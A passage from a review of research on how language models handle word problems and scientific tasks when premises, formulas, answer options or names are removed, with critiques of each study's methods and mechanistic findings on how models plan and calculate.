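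Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on memory or complex pattern matching. They also found that a model's reasoning was the same as on the intact problem when it gave the original answer. They suspect that the training data contained very similar problems.

However, many of the missing questions are easy to guess. In one of their examples, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. Most readers would expect the question to be how much profit he made. A model that guesses this and calculates the profit will give the original answer, with the same reasoning it would use for the full problem, even if it has never seen the problem. A model may also reach that answer without guessing the question, by calculating whatever it can from the numbers and ending with the profit.

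A careful reader could guess the missing question in some of these problems, which might well be a third of them, so a model's score should be compared with that share rather than with zero. Researchers could measure the share by giving people the same texts. They could also change the numbers in the problems to distinguish guessing the question from recalling the solution.

### Changing a number instead of deleting it

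Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made this kind of change to complete problems. They used 250 school problems in 11 languages and three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers wanted to know whether they did the calculation internally or had memorized the answer.

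For each model and language, the researchers kept only the problems that the model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each problem so that the old answer would be wrong, and counted how often the model still gave it. In English, the largest model repeated the old answer on 32% of the problems without written reasoning and on 20% with it. Across languages, the rate was typically about 30% without written reasoning and fell whenever the model could write its reasoning.

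These figures overstate recall. About 10% of the edits failed to change the answer, so even a perfect solver would repeat the old answer on those problems. The researchers again allowed ten attempts, which gives a model more chances to match the old answer. They also selected the problems where they most suspected recall, so the results don't show how much of a whole benchmark score comes from memory. Even on these English problems, recall may explain only about 10% of the largest model's answers when it writes out its reasoning.

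### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

When a number is missing, many models notice and then answer regardless. Fan and colleagues' experiment with incomplete GSM8K problems shows this most clearly in the length of the responses. They measured length in tokens:

| Model | Length, intact | Length, condition missing | Abstention, condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
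| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The last four are reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They wrote roughly two to four times as much when a condition was missing, while the other two wrote slightly less. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

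Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early, then kept doubting themselves, rereading the problem and guessing what the user meant. They conclude that the models lack critical thinking, but this behaviour is a failure to act on a correct judgement. A model that never noticed the gap would have little reason to write so much more. Training for reasoning also doesn't always reduce abstention, since o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table.

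How often models abstain also depends on the type of gap. When the researchers paired a story about cookies with a question about pencils, GPT-4o abstained 96.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84.3%. On competition problems with a premise removed, GPT-4o abstained 15.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3.8%. A solver may have to do much of the mathematics in a competition problem before noticing that something is missing.

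Later studies measure separately whether models notice that information is missing and whether they abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses one prompt to judge whether a response detected the missing conditions and another to judge whether it abstained from answering. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) marked the sentences in which models reasoned about missing information, and found that the models identified it within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Li and Gu (2026) report in *AbstentionOPSD* that when the small model Qwen3-4B explicitly states that a premise is missing, it still invents an answer more than 40% of the time.

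Strohmaier and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they gave senseless problems to five OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5. Of their 287 problems, 27 had missing information or an impossible context, such as the captain's age problem. Each model answered every problem five times, and the first author sorted all the replies by hand. One category was for replies in which the model noted the difficulty but continued anyway. For example, when a calculation left Jill with −3 peaches, GPT-4.1 called this unusual and continued "as per the math".

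On these 27 problems, all five models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly when the question had nothing to do with the story, as in the captain problem. They had more trouble with subtler faults. The newer models sometimes made a sensible assumption or adapted the problem, as GPT-5 did in 24% of its replies. But o3 simply calculated an answer in 29% of its replies, and in another 16% it noticed the difficulty and calculated one anyway.

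The captain problem is famous, so a model that correctly declines to answer it may have learned that response from its training data. A new problem with the same fault would be a better test of reasoning.

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems". Their results support the narrower claim that the models often fail to act on a fault in a problem. The researchers told the models only that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which implies that a solution exists. They also expect that models would do better if developers trained or prompted them to check whether a problem is realistic.

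### Whether models are repairing a mistake

A model may give a number because it treats the missing condition as a typing error. People asking for homework help sometimes leave out a word, and they usually want the answer to the problem they meant to type. Filling the gap is helpful in that case, so the model's answer is little evidence of whether it could recognise an unsolvable problem.

One of the *CogMath* tests supports this objection, although Liu and colleagues designed it to detect recall. They shuffled the words within each clause, treated the result as unsolvable, and counted a model as failing if it gave the original answer. GPT-4 failed on 30.8% of the GSM8K problems. But the shuffled version of Ali's problem still contains the $21, the $100 and the word "half", so a patient reader can put it back in order and get $71. The researchers suggest that models "over-correct" unsolvable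 problems into solvable ones because most problems in their training data have solutions.

Benchmarks may encourage this habit. When Strohmaier and colleagues drew 100 problems at random from SVAMP, a popular collection of elementary problems, they found that nine made no sense. SVAMP still lists an answer for each, so a model that pointed out the fault would be marked wrong.

The objection that a model may be repairing the problem can explain why it outputs "$50" or states an assumption. It can't fully explain why a model outputs "$71" when Ali's $21 is missing, because the model would still have to get the number 21 from somewhere. If that number is hard to guess, the model must have memorized either it or the answer.

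Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the objection directly. They collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed a condition in each so that the problem needed a different solution. One problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the changed version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Most of the changed problems have definite answers, but 32 have no solution.

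On average, models scored 52.0 points lower on the changed problems. The researchers then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow their literal wording. Scores on the changed problems with this instruction were still 46.9 points below scores on the original problems without it. The instruction also lowered scores on the original problems by about 3 points, because some models became too strict and questioned ordinary wording. The difference is therefore about 44 points when both versions include the instruction.

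Yan and colleagues conclude that typing errors can't explain the drop. Their result does show that a simple warning removes only a small part of it on average. The effect varied by model. The warning raised o1's score on the changed problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%.

The test is less convincing for problems without a solution, because telling a model that a problem is "guaranteed to be correct" could suggest that it has an answer, the opposite of what the researchers wanted to convey. The instruction still raised GPT-4.5's score on these problems from 13.1% to 30.6%, and adding an example of another unsolvable problem raised it to 58.1%. With both the instruction and the example, DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%. GPT-4.5's low initial score thus had much to do with how the prompt presented the task, while DeepSeek-R1's behavior was harder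 to change. It would be clearer to tell the model that the text is exactly as intended and that some of the problems have no answer.

### Abstention in 2026

Tsvilodub and colleagues' September 2026 study compared models with people. The researchers recruited 126 participants and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Participants saw school problems with one variable removed, everyday questions with no definite answer, and answerable questions of both kinds. They recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

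Reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, abstained less reliably than people, although their prompt warned that information might be missing. They also abstained less reliably than versions of the same models without the reasoning training. The comparison with people was not quite equal, because the participants first saw examples of both kinds of question and then had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to write a free response, so they could notice that information was missing and still be marked wrong for giving an answer. Asking people for an answer first, without mentioning that some questions have none, would have made the comparison fairer.

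The largest models have a similar difficulty outside mathematics. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of the 263 tasks had two versions, one that the agent should complete and one with a single change that meant it should refuse or ask for clarification. Some changes removed a detail from the user's request, and others made a tool fail or introduced conflicting evidence.

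On average, the agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have abstained. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro got both versions of a task right most often, at 59.5%. An agent that always acted or always abstained would score zero on this measure.

The tasks with a missing detail are the closest to a word problem with a condition removed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed the full version of such a task, it correctly abstained on the incomplete version 76.1% of the time, the highest rate of any model. Strict scoring explains part of the overall shortfall. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they took no harmful action but didn't say they were declining, which the researchers counted as a failure. In other cases the agents noticed the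 problem and carried on, as models did on the mathematics problems. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output.

Li and Gu's November 2026 experiment suggests that, at least in small models, much of the failure to abstain is a default behavior that developers can change with very little training. They tested three Qwen3 models on 744 questions from mathematics, history and science, some with missing information. Without instructions about abstaining, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models handled 47.0% and 47.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly. A two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised this to 74.8% and 78.7%.

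The researchers then trained each model on a single problem. The task was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the price falls to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the problem doesn't include the price of the first 16. The model wrote 32 responses without the instruction, and a frozen copy then processed them with the instruction. The training moved the model's word probabilities towards the copy's. The researchers repeated this ten times and never told the model that the problem was unanswerable.

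After this training, the two models handled 86.1% and 85.9% of the unanswerable questions correctly without any instruction. The 4-billion-parameter model did not improve when Li and Gu trained it on the same problem with the missing price restored, so the omission was necessary. Ten rounds of training on one problem about a payphone call could hardly have taught the models to detect missing premises in history and science, so they must already have had most of that ability.

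The training slightly reduced accuracy on answerable questions, from 90.6% to 87.1% for the smaller of the two models and from 92.1% to 89.1% for the larger, partly because the models now sometimes abstained when they should have answered.

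## Problems that stay solvable without the supplied formulas or statistics

When researchers delete from a prompt only what a competent solver should know, the main question is how many problems a model can still solve.

### Textbook problems without their formulas

Ran and colleagues conducted the cleanest test of this kind while building AtmosCoder-Bench, their August 2026 benchmark of textbook problems in atmospheric science. A model answers each problem with a short Python program, and the grader runs the program and checks the numbers it returns, so arithmetic errors have little effect.

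Of the 169 edited problems, 158 are missing at least one formula and 151 are missing at least one standard constant. Four models attempted each version three times, with their reasoning modes off. In the table, a problem is "lost" if the model solved it in most runs with the supplied knowledge but not without it, and "gained" if the reverse happened.

| Model | Accuracy as printed | Accuracy after deletion | Lost | Gained |
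|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 96.1% | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 95.1% | 89.5% | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 97.2% | 88.0% | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 87.6% | 69.0% | 37 | 4 |

GPT-5.5's four losses and two gains could easily be chance. If the deletions had no effect, a split at least as uneven as DeepSeek-V4-pro's ten losses and four gains would occur about 18% of the time. The results for the other two models are far too lopsided to be chance. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because it had helped to check the problems.

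The four models' scores spanned about 10 points when the prompts included the formulas and 27 points when they didn't. Testing only with the original wording would have hidden most of the difference between the smallest model and the rest.

Of the 169 problems, 45 broke for at least one model: 32 for exactly one, eight for two, three for three, and two for all four. Qwen-3.5-9B accounted for 37 of the 45, so at least 24 broke for it alone. One would expect this if a small model remembers fewer formulas. But the other eight of the 45 broke only for larger models, so a smaller memory can't be the whole explanation. Some of those eight are probably ordinary variation between runs, which would also explain most of the gains.

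The benchmark's published problems are the stripped versions, and other results on them suggest that small models often have the knowledge they need but don't use it reliably. Across all 436 problems, Qwen-3.5-9B solved 79.1% in at least one of three runs but only 43.6% in all three. Turning on its reasoning mode raised its average accuracy from 63.4% to 76.9%. Extra thinking can help a model retrieve a formula, derive it or avoid other mistakes, though it can't add a formula to the model's memory.

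One problem that can be solved without the formula is to find how high a layer of air at 20 °C and 68% relative humidity has to rise before fog forms. A standard rule is to take the gap between the air's temperature and its dew point, about six degrees here, and multiply it by 125 metres for each degree, which gives 0.76 km. GPT-5.5's program got the right answer without this rule by searching numerically for the height at which the air becomes saturated. When GPT-5.5 had to answer in prose, it gave 0.61 km, about what one gets by dividing the gap by the rate at which rising air cools. That calculation is wrong because the dew point also falls as the air rises.

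Models can also fail when there is hardly anything to recall. Another problem describes air flowing into a cyclone at 3 metres per second, 500 km from the centre, in a layer 1 km deep, and asks how fast the air rises. The air that enters through the side of this flat cylinder has to leave through the top, so

3 × 2π × 500,000 × 1,000 = w × π × 500,000²,

and the speed w is 0.012 metres per second. Eleven of the 16 model configurations gave exactly half of this in at least some runs, because they left out the factor of two that comes from the areas. Printing a formula would have prevented this mistake too, although the models' difficulty was with the geometry.

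The smallest model's 18.5-point loss therefore measures how much it depends on knowledge supplied in the prompt, not a lack of reasoning. It still solved 69% of the problems with that information removed, and a model that could only substitute into supplied formulas would have solved very few of them.

### Calculation questions without answer options

Researchers can also remove the answer options, since a calculation question has the same answer with or without them. Ran and colleagues compared the two formats on 670 questions, ten from each of 67 templates in an earlier benchmark. They tested three models in both formats themselves. The table shows multiple-choice scores corrected for guessing, and calculated answers are counted as correct if they are within 20% of the key.

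| Model | With options | Options hidden | Gap | Gap without faulty keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 26.7 |

For three older models, the researchers compared their results with multiple-choice scores that the earlier benchmark's developers published, and found gaps in the same range. They report an overall range of 12 to 39 points, depending on the model and on whether the faulty questions are included.

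Faulty answer keys explained a good part of the gap between the calculated and multiple-choice scores. An audit found them in 19 of the 67 templates, and leaving these out raised the calculated scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. A wrong key penalises a correct calculation more than a choice of letter, because a model can still pick the option marked correct. Strict marking didn't explain the gap, since widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% raised the calculated scores by only 2 to 3 points.

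Having to write a program could also have lowered the calculated scores, but on the researchers' own 436 problems, capable models' scores in prose and in code differed by at most about 3 points. The weakest models may struggle to write working code, so for them the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of the options.

One remaining difference is in how questions that ask for several quantities are graded. A model that calculates has to get every quantity right, while one that sees the options only has to choose a letter. A solver who gets each of two quantities right 90% of the time, independently, would get both right only 81% of the time, but could often identify the correct option from one of them. Part of the gap may therefore come from grading whole answers rather than from guesswork or elimination.

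### Newsvendor orders when the distribution is stated

In decision tasks, researchers can instead check whether a model's decision follows the statistics in the prompt. The table gives the average orders in Liu and colleagues' newsvendor experiments for two costs and three demand distributions between 1 and 300.

| Demand | Unit cost | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
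| Evenly spread | 3 francs | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 |
| Evenly spread | 9 francs | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 |
| Bell-shaped | 3 francs | 184 | 181 | 170 | 154 |
| Bell-shaped | 9 francs | 117 | 176 | 158 | 154 |
| Skewed | 3 francs | 165 | 168 | 166 | 145 |
| Skewed | 9 francs | 135 | 164 | 139 | 147 |

GPT-4's average orders stayed between 164 and 182 in all six conditions, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225. It came within 3 units of the best order in the third and fifth rows, probably only because the best order there happened to lie near its usual one. With evenly spread demand, tripling the cost should have lowered the order by 150 units. GPT-4 and GPT-4o lowered theirs by 7, LLaMA-8B raised its order by 11, and the students in the original experiment lowered theirs by 43.

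These models had every statistic they needed and hardly used the cost, so deleting it would have changed little. A researcher who ran only the stripped version might have concluded that the models could manage without the cost. The models' weak response to the cost may come partly from the design, because each run included both costs and earlier orders could have influenced later ones.

Liu and colleagues also printed the formula and moved the range of demand to between 901 and 1,200, where the best orders are 1,125 and 975. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976. GPT-4 came close, with 1,112 and 980, while LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,001 at both costs. LLaMA-8B's first order was 123 units too low in a range of only 300, though the paper's error figures of −11% and +3% make its errors look modest. GPT-4o could clearly use the cost when it had the formula. The range also changed, so it is uncertain how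 much of the improvement came from the formula.

*AIM-Bench* measures the pull towards average demand with an anchoring factor, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

A model that orders the best quantity has an α of 0, and one that orders average demand has an α of 1. GPT-4o had α values of 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task. GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.4, which would mean ordering roughly 195 units in the 225-unit problem. DeepSeek-V3 had an α of 1.375, so it adjusted in the wrong direction, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite showed no anchoring. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

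A prompt encouraging slow, deliberate thinking reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's α from 0.7 to 0.255 under one wording and from 0.74 to 0.245 under the other. Unless that prompt also hinted at the method, the model was already able to use the statistics much better than its first orders suggested.

The next step would be to replace the stated distribution with past sales. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how models might treat such data, because they told the models the demand after each round. When the distribution is known and each round is independent, last round's demand is irrelevant to the next order. Yet when demand was evenly spread, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their orders towards the latest demand 83% to 100% of the time after the largest errors, depending on which cost came first. People did so 17% to 38% of the time and mostly left their orders unchanged.

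*AIM-Bench* reports the opposite, that models chase recent demand less than people do. It measures this by the correlation between each order and the previous demand, while Liu and colleagues count the direction of each change, so a tiny step towards demand counts as much as a large one. If the prompt gave only past sales, recent demand would be evidence about the distribution, and it would be harder to tell a reasonable adjustment from an overreaction.

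### Bandit tasks and summarised histories

In a bandit task, the solver chooses repeatedly between several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so it has to learn entirely from past outcomes. It has to try each option often enough to find the best one, but choosing a poor option yields less on average than choosing the best one.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave such tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many different prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with one prompt, which had it reason in writing and gave it a summary of how often it had chosen each option and the average payoff. Written reasoning wasn't enough when the prompt gave the raw list of past choices and payoffs instead.

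The raw list of results contains everything in the summary. Suppose a model has pressed a blue button eight times and won four times, and a green button twice and won nothing. The summary is "blue: 8 presses, average 0.5; green: 2 presses, average 0", which anyone can work out from the ten results. Removing the summary therefore leaves the task solvable but adds some bookkeeping. It also removes a hint, because reporting the number of presses draws attention to how little evidence there is about the green button.

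A model that does worse without the summary may have trouble counting, or may not realise that the counts matter. Asking it to state the counts and averages before it chooses would distinguish these explanations. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well count correctly without help.

### Asking for the formula with no data at all

A reversed test withholds the numbers and asks for the formula. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* to find out which published formulas models already know. They collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines and told each of 14 models only what the input and output variables were, so the models had no values to substitute.

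Each model wrote each formula as a program five times, and the researchers counted a formula as recalled if at least three attempts had the same structure as the best published formula. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of 46 others. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recalled 44.1% of the formulas.

This criterion is demanding because the benchmark contains 291 published formulas for its 118 problems, so a model could remember a different published formula and still fail. The score may also reflect some derivation, since a solver can sometimes work out a law's form from the quantities involved. Even so, when no leading model can produce a formula, printing it in a question does more than remind the model of it. Ran and colleagues' textbook formulas were different, because at least one strong model could solve every stripped problem.

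Huang and colleagues then gave the models data and asked them to find a formula that predicted new observations. On the 11 problems whose formula every model knew, the models beat the best published formula 12% of the time on average and roughly matched it 49% of the time. On the 46 problems whose formula no model knew, they beat it 36% of the time and matched it 16% of the time.

A model that remembers a formula may tend to use it without looking for a better one. Or well-known formulas may be well known because they fit well, which leaves less to improve. The comparison can't show which explanation is right because the groups contain different problems. A better fit also isn't always a better law. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

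A second experiment separated recall from discovery more clearly. The researchers changed the structure of each published formula, for example by adding a term, and built a simulator that followed the new version. The models chose measurements and tried to work out the hidden formula from the results. They found at least the published part 92% of the time when every model knew the original and 61% of the time when none did. They found the complete new formula 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they knew the original. Knowing a formula evidently helped the models reproduce it but not notice what had changed. GPT-6 did much better than average, finding the complete formula 42% of the time overall and 39% of the time when no model knew the original.

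### Games without their names

Another test keeps the numbers but removes a familiar name. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated games in which two players choose actions at the same time and one player's gain is the other's loss. The prompt gave only a table of payoffs. The model had to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

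Suppose that the first player wins 2 if both choose action A, wins 1 if both choose B, and loses 1 otherwise. If the second player chooses A with probability q, the first player's two actions earn

A: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

B: −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q

on average. These are equal when q = 0.4. The same calculation for the other player also gives 0.4, so in equilibrium each player chooses A 40% of the time.

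Nie and colleagues accepted approximate answers. They added up what the two players could gain by switching to their best replies, divided the sum by twice the range of payoffs, and counted any result below 0.10 as a success. In this example, if both players choose A half the time, the first can gain 0.25 by always choosing A, and the second can gain 0.25 by always choosing B. The result is 0.5/6, or 0.083, so an answer that ignores the payoffs would pass. Answers produced without solving the game can therefore succeed some of the time, and the researchers measured how well two simple rules did. One mixes all the actions equally. The other, a cautious rule, has each player always choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

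| Actions per player | Qwen3.5-9B | With three solved examples | Equal mixing | Cautious rule | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 10% | 18% | 72% | 100% |
| 3 | 18% | 2% | 4% | 74% | 97% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% | 4% | 28% | 61% |

The untrained model did far worse than the cautious rule, even though the researchers counted the best of its four attempts at each game. With 50 games of each size, 2% is one game and 4% is two, so the model did no better than equal mixing on the largest games in the table.

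The model's low scores on anonymous games show that it couldn't reliably calculate equilibria in this format. According to the paper, the model is perfect on textbook games, and the contrast shows that it was recalling those answers by name. But the anonymous games also had new, random payoffs, while many textbook games have much simpler solutions and some, such as the prisoner's dilemma, aren't zero-sum. Giving the model the same payoffs with and without the name would isolate the effect of the name.

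The answer format may also have lowered the scores, because the model had to reply with only a structured list of probabilities. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid list only 8% of the time and scored close to zero, so Nie and colleagues don't interpret its result as a measure of reasoning.

The researchers trained the small model on solved games with two and three actions, generating new payoffs each time so that it couldn't memorise the answers. It then solved 61% of games with five actions and 32% of games with seven, sizes it hadn't seen in training. It also solved about 95% of three-action games hidden inside tables with 12 actions per player, where the added actions were never worth choosing. That fell to 6% when the rest of the table was random. The trained model evidently used the payoffs to rule out bad actions, so its earlier failures didn't reflect a fixed limit.

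### Examples that suppress a known law

Solved examples made the untrained model worse at these games, and they can have a similar effect in science. Jang, Park and colleagues wrote 60 tasks based on laws from university courses for *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026). In one, the model gets temperature readings from a cooling object and has to predict when the object will reach a given temperature. The model can recall Newton's law of cooling, use the readings to find the law's two unknown quantities, and calculate the time.

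GPT-5.2 attempted each task 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten examples that followed the same law. The examples gave only inputs and answers. GPT-4o then read the written reasoning and judged whether GPT-5.2 had used the law, fitted a pattern to the examples or data, or mixed the two.

| Field | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples | Used the law, without examples | Used the law, with examples |
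|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

In every field, examples made the model less likely to rely on the law. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 73.2% to 71.8%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

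One economics task is to calculate the consumer surplus in a market with two competing firms. Consumer surplus is the benefit buyers get from paying less than they were willing to pay. Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived the formula and got the correct answer, 1,481.5. With examples, it calculated the right quantity of goods, 66.7, but then estimated the surplus by drawing a straight line between two examples with quantities of 60 and 70. This gave 1,544.8, which is wrong because the surplus doesn't rise in a straight line with quantity and also depends on how steeply demand falls as the price rises.

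Switching methods explains only about half of the drop in economics. Accuracy also fell among the answers that still used the law, from 88.3% to 78.2%. If accuracy on those answers had stayed at 88.3%, overall accuracy would have been about 81% instead of 72.7%. So the examples must have interfered in some other way too, unless the model mainly kept using the law on the harder tasks.

In geoscience, Jang and colleagues argue that the higher accuracy hides a loss of scientific reasoning, because some correct answers came from fitting patterns. But accuracy also rose among answers that used the law, from 54.1% to 71.6%. The model had often recalled the right formula but applied it with the wrong convention for a parameter, and the examples showed which convention the question required. Using examples this way is legitimate, and it suggests that some of the original questions were ambiguous.

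The classification depends on what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer, although GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 96 of 100 samples. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, examples again lowered accuracy in economics and raised it in geoscience. The effects in the other three fields were small and inconsistent.

These results matter for tests that delete formulas from prompts containing examples. The examples may already have led the model to fit a pattern instead of using the formula. Deleting the formula would then change little, even for a model that depends on printed formulas when there are no examples. Running the prompts with and without the formula, each with and without the examples, would reveal this.

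## Separating the setting-up of a problem from the arithmetic

A model can set up a problem correctly and still miscalculate the answer. Suppose a researcher changes the newsvendor's cost to 3.30 francs, the price to 11.90 francs and the range of demand to 1 to 287. The analysis stays the same, but the arithmetic changes from 300 × 9/12 to 287 × 8.60/11.90. The best order is now 208, and a model that has to answer without writing out any steps may well get it wrong.

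If a model sets up 90% of problems correctly and calculates half of those correctly, its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%. If harder numbers lower its success at calculating to 30%, its accuracy falls to 27%, even though it sets up just as many problems correctly. Deleting a formula can have a similar effect if it leaves the model more to calculate. Researchers have to measure the two skills separately to find out which one failed.

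### Formulation and calculation on the same problems

Cheng and colleagues separated setting up a problem from doing the arithmetic by using four versions of each problem. One version asks what Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, which requires both skills. Another asks for the value of 12 × (50/60), which tests only calculation. The other two ask for the expression, one in numbers and one in letters, which tests only formulation.

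The experiments used seven Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, where a solution takes two to eight steps, and from SVAMP, where it takes one. One set of prompts told the models to answer without showing any reasoning, and another told them to think step by step.

When answering directly, the models were better at formulating GSM8K problems than at doing the calculations. Written reasoning helped mainly with calculation. The table shows how many percentage points it added for four models.

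| Version | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Calculation only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gain of 58.2 points means that Qwen2.5 32B got at most 41.8% of the calculations right when it answered directly. It wrote the right expression in letters for 76.8% of the problems. Llama-3 8B got at most 35.2% of the calculations right when it answered directly, and wrote the right expression for 45.7% of the problems.

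Cheng and colleagues conclude that when a model scores low without written reasoning, the cause may be poor arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. They suggest that the same may be true when accuracy falls on altered versions of a problem.

On SVAMP, by contrast, even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters calculated well, often better than they formulated the problems. A single operation such as 5 − 3 is easy, but choosing the operation and its inputs requires reading the problem carefully. In one problem, Paco has x salty and y sweet cookies, eats z sweet and u salty ones, and the question is how many salty ones are left. The answer, x − u, uses only two of the four quantities.

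The GSM8K result is therefore about chains of operations. A model that has to give the value of (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 immediately must do three operations without writing down intermediate results.

### What happens inside the models

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each updating a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Cheng and colleagues examined these lists in Llama-3 8B while it solved simple one-operation problems. At the position just before the answer, signs of the operation, such as "plus", appeared from about layer 13. The two numbers from the problem appeared at about layer 15, and the calculation began at about layer 18.

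To check that the model uses this information, the researchers copied the list from one problem into another at a single layer and let the model finish. In one test, the first problem's solution was 5 + 3 = 8 and the second's was 11 − 7 = 4.

- Copying from the first problem to the second at layer 13 or 14 made the answer 18 more likely. This is 11 + 7, so the copy had carried over the addition but not the numbers.
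- At layer 15, the copy began to carry the first problem's numbers too, so 18 became less likely and 8 more likely.
- By layer 18, the model was almost certain to answer 8.

They also copied activations from a problem with the answer x − y into one with the answer 5 + 3. The model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2, which is 5 − 3. This worked even when the two stories were unrelated, so the model seems to represent subtraction in a similar way whether a problem uses letters or numbers. Two Qwen2.5 models showed the same order of steps.

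This is good evidence that the models work out the operation before they calculate, but weaker evidence that they understand the situation, because a single verb, such as "buys" or "eats", often determines the operation in these simple problems. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of problems with two operations when it answered directly, so the researchers couldn't usefully study longer chains of operations in that model.

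Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied longer problems in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They found that the model drops the details of the story by about layer 22, fixes the plan of operations by layer 36, inserts the numbers at layer 40, and does the calculation in the remaining layers.

They then used this order to study why an irrelevant sentence can make a model fail. They paired problems containing a distracting sentence with versions containing a harmless sentence with the same numbers, and kept the pairs where the model failed only on the distracting version. Replacing the model's representation of the distracting version with that of the harmless one fully restored the right answer up to layer 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36, when the model's wrong plan was already in place.

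Failures of this kind come from formulation, so Cheng and colleagues' suggestion about altered problems doesn't hold for all alterations. Qu and Gomes also identified 297 attention heads (components that move information between words) that seemed responsible for the plan. Switching them off lowered accuracy to 2% on problems the model had solved before. In 91% of a sample of these failures, the model had read the problem correctly but used the wrong operations or left some out. Switching off the same number of other heads left accuracy at 98%.

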